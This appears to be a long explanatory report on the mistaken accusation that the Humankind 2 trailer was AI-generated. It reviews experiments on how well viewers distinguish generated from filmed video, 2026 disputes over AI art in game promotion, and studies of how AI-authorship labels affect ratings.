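Goldman pointed to an even closer precedent, writing that births in different eras had been a format for AI clips some time ago. The trend seemed to have died out, so it was odd for a studio to take it up now, when feeling against AI was so strong. Goldman named no particular clips, and called the trailer probably the first case of an AI trend crossing into the "real world", which would be hard to verify. The directors said they had never seen a birth shown from the newborn's viewpoint. Both accounts could be accurate if the earlier clips showed births from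 the outside. Either way, viewers who recognised the format could think the trailer was generated without believing that BETC had copied anything.

Someone who has seen dozens of first-person history clips, all of them AI-generated, has some reason to suspect that the next one is too. Zwiezen also noted that other games at Gamescom did use generative AI and that people were already nervous about it.

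Whether the footage seems likely to be AI-generated depends on which kind of video the viewer has in mind. Anonymous social media accounts normally used AI to make first-person history videos, because hardly any of them could afford to film actors as Vikings on a longship. Live-action shoots are not unusual for trailers that an established studio commissions from a large advertising agency. The Humankind 2 trailer was both a first-person history video and a studio trailer, and the people who called it slop judged it by what they expected of the anonymous videos.

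## How well can people tell generated video from filmed video?

The viewers who thought a model had generated the whole Humankind 2 trailer were wrong, but the mistake is common. In five experiments from 2025 and 2026, people called 24 to 42 per cent of real clips AI-generated and recognised only 53 to 64 per cent of AI-generated clips. That is better than guessing, but one person's impression is still weak evidence of whether a clip is real.

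### Five experiments

All five experiments had roughly the same design. Researchers showed viewers equal numbers of real and generated clips, one at a time, and asked after each whether it was real or AI-generated. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated clips viewers correctly call AI-generated. The false alarm rate is the share of real clips they wrongly call AI-generated, and it matters more in a dispute about filmed footage.

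Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025, roughly matching the population by age, gender and race. For each of 21 everyday topics, they used one real clip and one generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and no viewer saw both clips on a topic. This makes theirs the best controlled of the large experiments, because viewers could not learn that certain subjects were usually fake.

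Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, compared three ways of generating a clip. Their designers made clips from text prompts with Veo 3, animated still pictures with LTX Video, and used Wan VACE for outpainting, which extends a filmed shot beyond the edges of its frame. The 87 viewers recognised 79 per cent of the animated stills as AI, 49 per cent of the outpainted shots and 43 per cent of the clips made from text. They also mistook 52 per cent of the real nature footage for AI. Given the overall false alarm rate, that implies they mistook about 28 per cent of the real film and historical clips, if there were equal numbers of each kind.

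*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a narrower subject: one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, took part in 232 sessions of 30 clips. Ten clips in each session came from the new collection, whose generated clips were made with seven models. The other twenty came from two collections built mainly around deepfakes, in which software swaps or animates a person's face. Viewers caught 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in those two collections but only 53 per cent of the newly generated clips, and they mistook real clips for fakes at similar rates in all three. Most earlier research also concerned deepfakes, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 papers, cited in *DF26*, found that people did little better than chance.

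The largest experiment is Runway's *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, in which 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips. Runway's Gen-4.5 model generated half of them, starting from the first frames of the real clips. Runway sells video models, so it has an interest in showing that viewers can't tell the difference, but it used the model's first attempt each time instead of picking the best of several.

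Runway announced that over 90 per cent of participants could not reliably distinguish generated video from filmed video, because only 99 people got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. If every viewer had exactly the average 57 per cent chance of being right about each clip, about 8 per cent would reach 15 by luck, close to the 9.5 per cent who did. A test of 20 clips is too short to show whether a minority of viewers are skilled at telling the two apart.

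Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched laboratory demonstrations and stock footage without identifiable people. Viewers judged 71 per cent of the demonstrations correctly, but only 62 per cent of the stock footage, which professionals had edited. Shi and colleagues report errors as shares of all judgements, so the rates in the table are converted from their figures.

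| Experiment | AI models | Viewers | Clips per viewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | 973 | 18 | 61.5% | 36.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 87 | 36 | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues | seven, including Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0 | about 118 | 10 per session | 52.6% | 24.0% |
| Runway | Gen-4.5 | 1,043 | 20 | 56.1% | 42.0% |
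| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 40 | 20 | about 64% | about 31% |

### Why overall accuracy is misleading

Reports of such experiments usually lead with overall accuracy, the share of all clips that viewers judged correctly. It was 62 per cent in Xue and colleagues' experiment and works out at 64 per cent for the new clips in *DF26*. Despite this similar accuracy, the first group of viewers mistook more than a third of the real clips for generated ones, while the second mistook less than a quarter. A studio with a filmed trailer would much prefer the second group, which is less likely to call the trailer generated.

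Overall accuracy depends on both how well viewers can distinguish generated clips from filmed ones and how readily they say "AI". Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately. It assumes that each clip looks artificial to the viewer to some degree, and that generated clips look more artificial on average, though some filmed clips look more artificial than some generated ones. The viewer sets a threshold and says "AI" to any clip that looks more artificial than that.

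Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two kinds of clip. The criterion, c, describes where the viewer puts the threshold, in other words how readily he or she says "AI". Both come from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(40%) is about −0.25. A viewer who can't tell the difference at all has a d′ of 0. A negative c means the viewer leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c towards "real".

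A hypothetical viewer with a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false alarm rate of 40 per cent has a d′ of 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.78 using unrounded values. If the viewer then reads several articles about AI slop and becomes more suspicious but no better at seeing the difference, the hit rate might rise to 78 per cent and the false alarm rate to 50 per cent. The table also includes an equally sensitive but more trusting viewer.

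| Hypothetical viewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50% | 22% | 64% | 0.77 | +0.39 |
| At first | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After becoming suspicious | 78% | 50% | 64% | 0.77 | −0.39 |

The suspicious viewer catches more AI videos and may well feel more perceptive as a result, but would also wrongly call 50 out of 100 real trailers AI, compared with 22 for the trusting viewer. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. The threshold for calling a video AI is partly a choice, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that people can move it according to how much each kind of mistake matters to them. A player who hates being fooled and loses nothing by wrongly accusing a studio has good reason to set it low.

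By the same arithmetic, the hit rate of 52.6 per cent that Shykula and colleagues call "barely above chance" was well above it. Viewers who saw no difference would have said "AI" to generated clips as often as to real ones, which was 24 per cent of the time. Their d′ was about 0.77, higher than the 0.64 that the overall rates of Xue and colleagues give. Shykula and colleagues make the comparison correctly for their hardest case, the LTX 2.3 model animating a still picture. Viewers caught 25 per cent of its clips, so they apparently could not tell them from real footage.

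Sarfraz and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that viewers had a general bias towards assuming that clips were synthetic. The viewers labelled 57 per cent of the generated clips and 36 per cent of the real ones "AI", which is fewer than half of all clips, and the bias measure c is slightly positive. They may have leaned towards "AI" on nature footage, but not overall.

None of the five groups was biased towards answering "AI" overall. People called real clips AI mainly because they had trouble seeing the difference. An unbiased viewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.65 will call about 37 per cent of real clips AI. If the same viewer became cautious enough to call only 5 per cent of real clips AI, with no change in sensitivity, they would mistake about 84 per cent of generated clips for real ones.

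### Do warnings, training or expertise help?

Reminding people that AI video exists seems to make them more doubtful. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated videos to some of their 100 participants and real ones to the rest, then showed everybody real videos. Those who saw AI videos first reported more doubt that the later videos were authentic and less confidence in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly labelled the AI videos. Some of the Gamescom audience were in a similar position, having just watched trailers for games whose makers disclosed AI use.

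Shi and colleagues found that viewers of generated clips made larger eye movements, and rested their eyes for less time on each point, when they were trying to detect AI than when they were following what happened. The same viewers' eye movements did not clearly differ between real and generated clips, and depended more on what they believed they were seeing.

However, people may be less suspicious than they think. In an experiment with still images, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70 per cent of one group and 89 per cent of the other said they preferred to answer "AI-generated" when they could not decide. Yet both groups called only about 20 per cent of the real images AI, and they missed 42 and 60 per cent of the generated ones.

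Nearly all the good evidence on training also comes from still images. For deepfake videos, *Spotting fakes* (Holmes, Somoray and colleagues, 2025) says that improving human detection "has proven difficult". With images, several attempts taught people to catch more fakes but also led them to mistake more real images for fakes. In one study by Chen and colleagues, training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that Chen and colleagues suspected people became too suspicious because the training included no real images. The short tips tested in that paper improved people's judgement without making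 them more sceptical of real pictures.

Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated pictures and seven real ones. The real ones had flaws from compression or poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove a picture is AI-generated. The analysts' d′, a measure of how well they could tell generated pictures from real ones, rose by 0.36. They also became slightly more likely to answer "AI", but that change could be due to chance.

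Kamali and colleagues also report that accuracy on real images rose by 14 percentage points after the lesson, but that figure is almost certainly too high. Half of the analysts judged one set of images before the lesson and a second set after it, and the other half took the sets in reverse order. The 14 points are the difference between the two halves' improvements. Both halves had the lesson, so the difference mainly reflects which set was harder. When the two halves are averaged, the share of generated images that analysts caught rose from about 78 to 86 per cent, and the share of real images they wrongly called generated fell from about 36 to 33 per cent. The lesson therefore made them better at telling the two apart, but only slightly reduced false alarms.

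Experience helps only somewhat. Before the lesson, analysts who had worked in digital forensics got about 74 per cent of the images right, compared with 63 per cent for those who had not. But those with more than a year's experience did no better than those with less, and each group had only about ten people. Some people may be naturally better at spotting generated images. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising people. After training with pictures of faces, they had a d′ of 0.74, where zero means they could not tell real from generated faces. Ordinary participants who had the same training were still guessing, and neither group was biased towards answering "AI".

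Working on video models may not help much either. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reported that even Runway's co-founder could not tell the company's output from real footage. None of the five video experiments looked at visual effects artists separately, though they would be the most interesting people to test in a case like Humankind 2. Sarfraz and colleagues deliberately recruited people with no professional experience of video, computer graphics or AI.

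Confidence is a poor guide to who is right. Xue and colleagues divided their viewers into four groups by score. The lowest group got 45 per cent of the clips right and was on average 62 per cent certain of its answers, while the top group got 82 per cent right and was 67 per cent certain. Luck exaggerates the gap in scores a little, because each person saw only 18 clips. People who rated their own AI literacy highly did perform better, but they still overrated themselves.

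In *This Is the Kind of Video Your Mom Will See*, Novak (2026) described a popular joke that older people believe any AI video, and added that everyone can be fooled. Xue and colleagues' results support both points. Older viewers did worse than younger ones but were not correspondingly less confident, and younger viewers also made many mistakes.

### Why counting fingers no longer works

For a few years, the usual advice was to look at the hands. Early image models often drew six fingers or fused two together. Hands are small and partly hidden in most photographs, and their positions vary widely, so the models learned what a patch of hand looks like before they learned how a whole hand fits together. Larger models with more and better training material have mostly overcome this. The Nation (2026) reported that the best AI images no longer always have extra or mismatched limbs, and that they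 no longer give viewers an uncanny feeling. In Runway's experiment, people still did somewhat better with faces, hands and human actions (58 to 65 per cent right) than with animals and architecture (45 to 47 per cent).

Engineers can try to remove any fault that viewers can describe. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, even propose using the best detection software to train more realistic video models. People who post AI videos can also generate several versions and publish the one without visible mistakes, as the designers working for Sarfraz and colleagues did with their test clips. Normal-looking hands are therefore no longer a reason to trust a video, although a sixth finger in a sharp frame is still a good reason to suspect AI.

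Even practised viewers often fail to recognise video from the newest commercial models. Liang and colleagues had 20 reviewers judge more than 16,000 generated clips of wars, disasters and other crises. Three reviewers judged each clip, so each reviewer saw about 2,400 on average. They recognised 69 per cent of the clips from open-source models as generated, but 53 per cent of those from commercial models and only 41 per cent of those from a model called Seedance 2.0. Five reviewers in a row judged 633 of the generated clips to be real. The reviewers also mistook real footage for generated video 23 per cent of the time.

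The faults that remain are often brief and away from the centre of attention. In one of Shi and colleagues' generated clips, a stick turns into two while most viewers are watching a balloon burst elsewhere in the picture. In another, a tennis ball changes from green to brown while a second ball rolls past. People who looked at the faulty spot were more likely to recognise the clip as AI.

When a video has no obvious errors such as extra fingers, viewers have to rely on vaguer signs, many of which also occur in filmed work. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) gave participants a list of visual cues that might have helped them decide whether a video was real or fake, including distortion, odd camera angles, shakiness, unusual backgrounds and inconsistent lighting. The Humankind 2 trailer's wide lens, newborn's viewpoint and compositing can account for several of these without any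 AI, so a viewer who carefully checked the trailer against the list could easily become more convinced that it was generated.

### From test clips to a trailer

These experiments can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate for the Humankind 2 trailer. Their real clips were mostly plain footage, and none of the five tested a trailer that combines actors, CGI and compositing. Such a trailer probably draws more false alarms than a clip of somebody cooking, because parts of it are artificial. The closest match is the film and historical footage in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment, which had an implied false alarm rate of about 28 per cent, but that footage amounted to a dozen clips at most.

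Other differences favour the studio, because they make viewers less likely to suspect a trailer. Participants in an experiment know that some of the clips are fake and have to judge every one. People watching a games show can enjoy a trailer without asking how it was made. They also have sound and more than a minute of footage, and they know that an established studio released it. The false alarm rate among ordinary viewers may therefore have been far below 24 per cent. The weight a suspicion deserves also depends on how common AI trailers are, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

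Even if only a small share of viewers thought the trailer was AI-generated, that would have been enough to cause the backlash. If 200,000 people watched it and 2 per cent of them thought so, that would be 4,000 people, and a few dozen angry posts are enough for a news story. The trailer also had nine scenes, any of which could have made a viewer suspicious. If a viewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding any one scene suspicious and judges each separately, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 37 per cent. People on social media often read the accusation before they watch the video, whereas participants in experiments answer alone.

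Viewing conditions could make generated video easier or harder to identify. *Impact of Encoding on Perceived Quality and Authenticity of GenAI Videos* compressed 200 real and generated clips to five levels and found that compression changed how authentic they seemed, with effects that varied by content. Viewers of a streamed trailer may therefore judge it differently from viewers of the master copy. Comparison makes generated clips easier to identify. The 36 observers in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), who saw clips in pairs, reliably picked out the synthetic one. But people watching the Humankind 2 trailer had no generated version of the same nine births to compare it with.

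The making-of film left open whether an effects artist used a generative technique such as outpainting on part of a shot, and the experiments bear most directly on that question. In historical scenes, Sarfraz and colleagues' viewers identified only 32 per cent of the outpainted clips as AI, hardly more than the roughly 28 per cent of real film and historical clips that they wrongly called AI. *FakeParts* (2025) tested 80 people on clips from earlier models, many of which were only partly generated. They got 75 per cent right overall but had more trouble with subtle changes, such as a replaced patch within a real picture. Viewers could do little better than guess whether a patch of sky above the Viking longship was generated.

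## How often have players been right to suspect AI?

Players have been right several times in 2026, but nobody can say how often. Of seven game reveals that drew accusations of AI use, the makers of three admitted it. The accusation that a model generated the Humankind 2 trailer was wrong. The other three disputes are still open, though players are probably right in one.

### Suspicions the makers confirmed

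*Fallen* is an action game about a fallen angel who fights her way through Hell. The gaming site IGN published the first trailer, and Kotaku reported that viewers immediately complained about slick but lifeless pictures in it. One streamer called *Fallen* the most AI-looking game they had ever seen.

Brooke Burgess, who founded Superboo Studios and directs the game, then confirmed that the trailer contained AI-generated placeholders, which are temporary images meant to be replaced. They were flat images used to test ideas, such as how lost souls might react when the player speaks to them. Burgess said the video was an early "tone pitch" for possible funders and that the gameplay in it was real. The viewers were therefore right that the trailer contained AI art. The streamer's verdict on the whole game goes further than anything Burgess admitted, though only Burgess's word supports the claim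 that the gameplay was real.

In June, Panache Digital Games showed *1666: Amsterdam* at Summer Game Fest and put a playable prologue on Steam. The studio's founder, Patrice Désilets, helped create *Assassin's Creed*, so the game attracted attention. Players soon noticed oddities in the prologue. Aftermath's *1666* (2026) found "nonsensical buttons and mismatched stitching" in the key art, the game's main promotional image.

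Panache apologised within days, Gerblick (2026) reported on 10 June in *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo*. The studio said it had investigated with its "over a dozen" artists and found "early versions" of some portraits in the prologue and of some marketing images. It promised "human made" replacements and a full game without AI-generated assets. Panache did not say outright that AI had made the early versions, but its promise to replace them makes little sense otherwise.

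The studio called the episode an oversight. Aftermath did not believe that a whole team of professionals could look at that key art before release and forget to replace it. PC Gamer's *Once again players are right to suspect AI was used* objected that replacing the images later would not change how Panache had made the game. Either way, players identified AI images correctly, and the studio admitted it.

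The third admission came from BBG Entertainment, which is relaunching the 1983 platform game *Manic Miner*. Time Extension's *We Understand The Concerns The Community Has* (2026) reported that the company had used generative AI in its trailer. BBG said it had finished a playable version just in time for Gamescom and was "running out of time". This explanation is easier to believe than an oversight, because a small company in a hurry has an obvious reason to generate a trailer.

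### Graveyard Keeper 2

When Lazy Bear Games announced a sequel to Graveyard Keeper, some players thought the key art had the uncanny look of AI-generated images. One called it "an immediate turn-off" and preferred the charm of the original art. PC Gamer's *Graveyard Keeper devs respond as players make AI accusations* quoted these reactions but didn't quote anyone who had found a specific mistake in the picture.

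Players also had a reason for suspicion besides the picture. Slava Cherkasov, the studio's co-founder and technical chief, often posts in favour of AI, and in 2025 he had shared AI images inspired by the first game. He replied on Reddit, "we're not using the AI in Graveyard Keeper 2". He said he tries every model he can find, but that these experiments are unrelated to the game and that about eight artists make its art.

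The denial is clear, and Cherkasov was open about his own use of AI. But the size of the art team is poor evidence against AI use, since Panache employed more than a dozen artists and still released AI images. PC Gamer mentioned no sketches or working files showing how the artists made the picture. One player was satisfied with the reply, while another hoped it was true but wanted to see the finished game first. The case remains unresolved, and the public evidence gives little reason to lean either way.

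### The James Pond Legacy

System 3 issued a much more detailed denial about *The James Pond Legacy*, and it went much worse. The publisher is reissuing 12 versions of four games from the early 1990s about an underwater secret agent. The games keep their original graphics, but new 3D versions of the characters appear in the introduction and menus.

The cover art had already made people suspicious when System 3 released a trailer in August. Time Extension (2026) noted that the publisher had tried to head off questions by stating in its press release that "no generative AI was used in the creation of the artwork", but viewers still accused it of using AI. Nintendo Life (2026) pointed out that one character had four fingers on one hand and five on the other. Cartoon characters often have four fingers, but an artist would normally draw the same number on both hands.

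System 3 temporarily closed the comments under the trailer, then pinned a denial there with a link to a blog post about its methods. The post followed one character, a cow called the Bovine Bomber, from the original pixels to the new 3D picture. System 3 described the steps as manual redrawing, 3D rendering, clean-up in Photoshop and a final layer of painting.

Viewers then criticised the blog post in detail. In the original game, the cow's arm ends in a cannon shaped like a milk pail, but in the new picture it ends in an ordinary science-fiction blaster. Parrish (2026), in *People With Eyes Accuse System 3 Devs Of Using Gen AI*, quoted a Bluesky user who said that a human artist would immediately have recognised the pail. When System 3 reopened the comments, the accusations continued, and people were also angry that it had expected the explanation to convince them.

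Chris Sorrell, who created the character and worked as programmer, designer and artist on the first three games, raised a more technical objection in Time Extension's *I Hope They Choke On An AI-Generated Fishbone* (2026). He asked why anyone would redraw a finished design in Illustrator, a drawing program, on the way to a 3D model. He wanted to see a wireframe mesh, the net of points and lines that forms the model's surface.

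This request was reasonable because an artist who had built the cow in 3D would have the mesh on file and could publish a picture of it in minutes. Pictures of the supposed stages are much weaker evidence, since someone could make them afterwards, with or without AI. A mesh would not be conclusive either, because some generative tools now produce 3D models. Sorrell is not neutral, as he doesn't own the rights to his character and despises the collection, but the test is just as useful. System 3 does not seem to have published a mesh.

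Several unnamed sources later told Time Extension that the publisher, System 3, had contracted out both the development and the disputed artwork to Antstream, a company that streams old games. Antstream confirmed that it was involved, according to Time Extension's *We Now Know The Developer Behind The James Pond Legacy* (2026), but the claim that it made the artwork comes from the unnamed sources. If they are right, System 3 was vouching for another company's work, and its denial may have been sincere but wrong.

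The dispute continued into September. *James Pond Legacy Gets New Gameplay Trailer With Spelling Mistakes* (Santabarbara, 2026) reported strange artwork in a second trailer. The spelling mistakes are weak evidence of AI use, because people misspell words too. On 16 September, *James Pond Legacy GenAI Controversy "Has Damaged Confidence In System 3"* (McFerran, 2026) quoted the head of the company saying he had "heard that message". Neither that remark nor the one in the headline is an admission that anyone used AI.

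Several journalists treated the answer as obvious. Parrish's headline appealed to "people with eyes", and Plunkett (2026), in *Who Are We To Know If This Video Game Is Using AI*, made the same joke about eyeballs and brains. Hawking (2026), in *James Pond Creator Says He Hopes Publishers of Legacy Collection*, also thought the artwork and trailer seemed to rely heavily on generative AI. Hawking had written Gizmodo's much more cautious article on Humankind 2 the day before.

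Together, the mismatched hands, the lost milk pail and the missing mesh make it likely that somebody used a generative model, though each could have an innocent explanation. For example, a contractor who had never played the game might mistake a few dozen pixels for a gun. These details are better evidence than viewers' certainty, because some viewers were just as sure about Humankind 2. Without an admission or the working files, the case is still formally unresolved.

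### Stellar Blade: Blood Rain

The accusations against *Stellar Blade: Blood Rain* were never clearly resolved. The South Korean studio Shift Up announced the game at Summer Game Fest in June with a trailer set partly in a city full of Chinese signs. Viewers said some of the characters on the signs did not exist. They also found buildings that made little sense, and Kotaku (2026) thought the windows in the key art looked wrong. Push Square's *Stellar Blade* (2026), written by a fan of the first game, reported the allegations with regret.

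Shift Up's chief executive, Hyung-tae Kim, had made people more suspicious in January by saying that with AI tools "one person can perform the work of 100 people". He said his studio puts about 150 people on a game while Chinese competitors use 1,000 to 2,000. Kotaku asked Shift Up about the trailer but did not immediately get an answer.

On 31 July, Shift Up released a music video starring the game's heroine, Evie, that really was AI-generated. The studio disclosed in small print at the end that it had used material from the game, "regenerated with AI support", according to GamesRadar+'s *Following Stellar Blade*. Many fans hated the video. Kim replied that artists and modellers had spent more than a year creating Evie and that the AI was only "rendering and presenting" her, according to Push Square's *'I Feel Profoundly Disappointed'* (2026). Zotomayor (2026) wrote in *Stellar Blade* that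 this explanation was also poorly received, because human animators seemed to have been left out.

In September, Shift Up's technical chief, DongKi Lee, said the studio would "from now on" clearly separate material about the game from what he called experimental content.

Shift Up does not appear to have confirmed or denied the accusation players made in June about the first trailer. Its later music video, which it labelled as using generative AI, makes the accusation more plausible because it shows that the studio was willing to use the technology in promotion. But the video is a separate work and doesn't show how the signs in the trailer were made. Lee's promise doesn't settle the matter either, because it is about future material.

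### The cases compared

The table marks each case by what the evidence has established about the main accusation.

| Game | What viewers pointed to | The maker's answer | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | Slick, lifeless pictures | Admitted AI placeholders, said gameplay was real | No check of the gameplay claim | Confirmed |
| 1666: Amsterdam | Impossible buttons, mismatched stitching, odd portraits | Apologised, called it an oversight | Promise of human-made replacements | Confirmed |
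| Manic Miner | A trailer that looked generated | Admitted it, blamed lack of time | None needed | Confirmed |
| Humankind 2 | A general uncanny look | Said it was filmed, later denied any generative AI | Photographs and film of the shoot | Refuted for the footage, effects unchecked |
| Graveyard Keeper 2 | A general uncanny look, a co-founder's posts | Denied it | No working files | Unresolved |
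| The James Pond Legacy | Mismatched hands, a milk pail turned into a blaster | Denied it, published a step-by-step account | Viewers rejected the account, a contractor came to light | Unresolved, probably right |
| Stellar Blade: Blood Rain (first trailer) | Nonexistent Chinese characters, odd buildings | No known answer | A separate, labelled AI music video | Unresolved |

"Confirmed" means only that the maker used generative AI somewhere in what viewers saw. Someone who said AI made all of *Fallen* would therefore look right in this table, although Burgess admitted only to using it for some flat pictures.

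### Errors that other people can check

If a viewer says that a sign in the trailer contains a nonexistent Chinese character, anyone who reads Chinese can pause the video and check. Notebookcheck's *Generative AI in Stellar Blade* (2026) noted that most of the first game's players on Steam were from China, so many people are able to do this.

People make mistakes too, so an error points to AI only if a person would have been unlikely to make it. Artists normally type the text on a sign using a font, and a standard Chinese font contains real characters, so a typing mistake would produce the wrong character but not a nonexistent one. An image model draws the strokes as part of the picture, so it can produce something that merely resembles writing. That makes an invented character a good clue. But designers sometimes make up scripts for fictional worlds, and video compression can make a small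 sign illegible, so someone would have to rule out both before blaming a model.

Impossible buttons are a similar kind of clue. A model can produce a coat that looks fastened but whose parts don't fit together, a mistake a person would usually avoid because they know which side has the buttonholes. A tired illustrator might get one button wrong, but tiredness is a less convincing explanation for several such faults in the main promotional picture, which many people at a studio would normally see before release.

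The milk pail is weaker evidence than the buttons. Its shape is a joke about a cow, and a person who missed the joke could easily have drawn a gun. Or the artist may have changed the design on purpose. The change looked bad for System 3 because it had claimed that the character came from careful manual work on the original graphics.

Nobody can check a general impression in this way. If one viewer finds a picture lifeless and another doesn't, neither can point to anything that would change the other's mind. People who thought *Fallen* looked lifeless were right that it contained AI art, while people who had a similar feeling about Humankind 2 were wrong about the footage. Neither group could have known from the feeling alone whether they were right.

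A specific claim is also useful because it can be checked and found wrong. Gizmodo described exactly which parts of the running woman's shot in the Humankind 2 trailer were sharp, so it was possible to work out that a wide lens could produce the same picture. That would not have been possible if Gizmodo had said only that the shot felt artificial.

What people know about the maker is another reason for suspicion. Kim's remarks, Cherkasov's posts and System 3's earlier use of AI art, which Time Extension reported, make it more likely that these companies would use a generative model. This knowledge applies equally to everything a company releases, so it is a good reason to examine the pictures closely, but it can't identify which ones a model made.

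### Suspicion at Gamescom

The Humankind 2 trailer appeared at a show where a lot of AI use was public knowledge. In the Kotaku list of games to ignore, Parrish named ten whose makers had acknowledged using generative AI in some way, or planned to:

- *PUBG: Ded.Net*, *Train Sim World 7*, *Project Zeta*, *Like or Die* and *Aion 2* had AI disclosures on their Steam pages.
- *Crimson Desert*, *1666: Amsterdam*, *Crazy Taxi: World Tour* and *Zoopunk* were already known for it.
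- *Aniimo* had no disclosure on Steam, but its developers had written on Discord that AI was helping them with tasks such as testing.

Parrish then turned to games that had disclosed no AI use but whose companies were keen on AI or had used it elsewhere. *Road Kings* came under suspicion because its developer, Saber Interactive, had not at first disclosed its use of AI in another game, and *Nodus Fall* because its developer, Hoyoverse, was investing heavily in its own AI tools. Krafton's *Tarae: The Unbound* and NetEase's *Ananta* and *Sea of Remnants* came under similar suspicion. Parrish admitted that these games might contain no generative AI and regretted that the suspicion could hurt them anyway.

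Players have some reason to be suspicious, since several developers have disclosed AI use only after players caught them. A missing disclosure is therefore weak evidence that a game was made without AI. But even a reliable list of games that use AI would be little help in judging their trailers, because AI use elsewhere in a project doesn't show that the trailer's images are AI-generated. *Zoopunk* has a generative tool that lets players make their own items, and a studio can test a game with AI without using AI in its promotional art.

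The timing was also unlucky for Amplitude. By 21 August, System 3 had published its denial and its blog post, and many people had rejected both. Amplitude issued its first statement four days later. Anyone who had followed the James Pond dispute had just seen another company explain in detail how people had made its work by hand, in an account that looked false. Nobody has measured whether this made players less willing to believe Amplitude, but it probably did.

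### Why the cases give no success rate

Players were right in three of the four settled cases in the table, or 75 per cent. With the three unresolved cases included, the figure could range from 43 per cent (three of seven), if players were wrong about all three, to 86 per cent (six of seven), if they were right about all three. That range is too wide to be useful, and the way these cases became public is a bigger problem.

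Reporters write about an accusation when it spreads, when a company responds or when the story is interesting for some other reason. An accusation that gets six replies and fades away is never counted. A doubtful picture from a creator of *Assassin's Creed* is also more likely to make the news than the same picture from an unknown studio. A filmed trailer that people mistake for AI is an unusual story, which may have helped Humankind 2 get so much coverage.

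Settled cases are an especially misleading sample because accusations are much easier to confirm than to refute. A company can confirm one with a short Reddit post, but to refute one it needs evidence of how people did the work, which it may not have kept.

Suppose that players accuse 100 games of using AI and are right about 50 of them. If 30 of the 50 companies that used AI admit it, and only five of the other 50 can prove that they didn't, players will be right in 30 of the 35 settled cases, or 86 per cent, even though they were right about only half of all the games. The bias can also go the other way. If only five of the companies that used AI admit it and 20 of the others can prove that they didn't, players will be right in just 20 per cent of settled cases. The real numbers are unknown, so nobody can correct for the bias.

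Public accusations also leave out the AI images that nobody noticed. Parrish wrote that in some cases people knew about a game's AI use only because it was disclosed on Steam. Some of that use may have been invisible to players, but some may have been in pictures they saw and accepted. News reports don't count those misses, which are needed to calculate a hit rate, or all the human-made trailers that people watched without complaint, which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate.

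To measure how often players are right, researchers would have to choose a set of trailers before anyone had commented on them, record which ones viewers accused of using AI, and obtain the production files for all of them. Studios have little reason to share files for a trailer nobody has questioned, and no one seems to have tried this.

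## What does a false accusation cost?

Nobody has measured what a studio loses when people wrongly accuse it of using AI. The closest evidence comes from experiments that show people the same work under different labels, and from the sales of games that did use AI. The experiments suggest a modest average loss, mostly due to people who already dislike AI. The sales figures suggest a much bigger loss, but they don't separate the effect of AI use from the other reasons a game sells badly. There are no such figures for individual artists, only interviews and a few well-known cases, but some of the harm reported in them is severe.

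### The same work under two labels

In a label experiment, researchers give everyone the same picture or text, but tell some people that a human made it and others that an AI did. Any difference in the ratings, beyond chance, must come from people's beliefs about who made it. A false accusation works in a similar way, because the Humankind 2 trailer was the same film before and after a viewer read that it was slop.

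Todasco and Cesare tested this with fiction in *Know Your Author* (2026). The AI model Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words each, and participants recruited online in the United States each read one. The story was credited to a human writer called J. Taylor, credited to Claude, or shown without a byline. The results cover the 254 people who remembered the label and understood the story. The overall rating averages scores for creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend.

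| Author line | Readers | Overall rating (1–7) | Enjoyment (1–7) | Estimated writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 77 | 4.72 | 5.08 | 148 minutes |
| AI system | 83 | 4.52 | 4.88 | 6 minutes |
| None | 94 | 4.37 | 4.81 | 75 minutes |

The AI label lowered the overall rating by 0.2 points compared with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a gain of about a quarter of a point to a loss of about 0.6. The label had a much larger effect on perceived effort. Readers thought the story had taken J. Taylor about two and a half hours and Claude six minutes. Readers who thought the story took more work also tended to enjoy it more, though the link was moderate.

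The effect also depended on how readers felt about AI. Those who disliked it were less willing to recommend a story credited to Claude than one credited to J. Taylor, but the difference disappeared among those who liked it. An audience made up mostly of people hostile to AI would therefore probably mark a work down by more than the average of 0.2 points.

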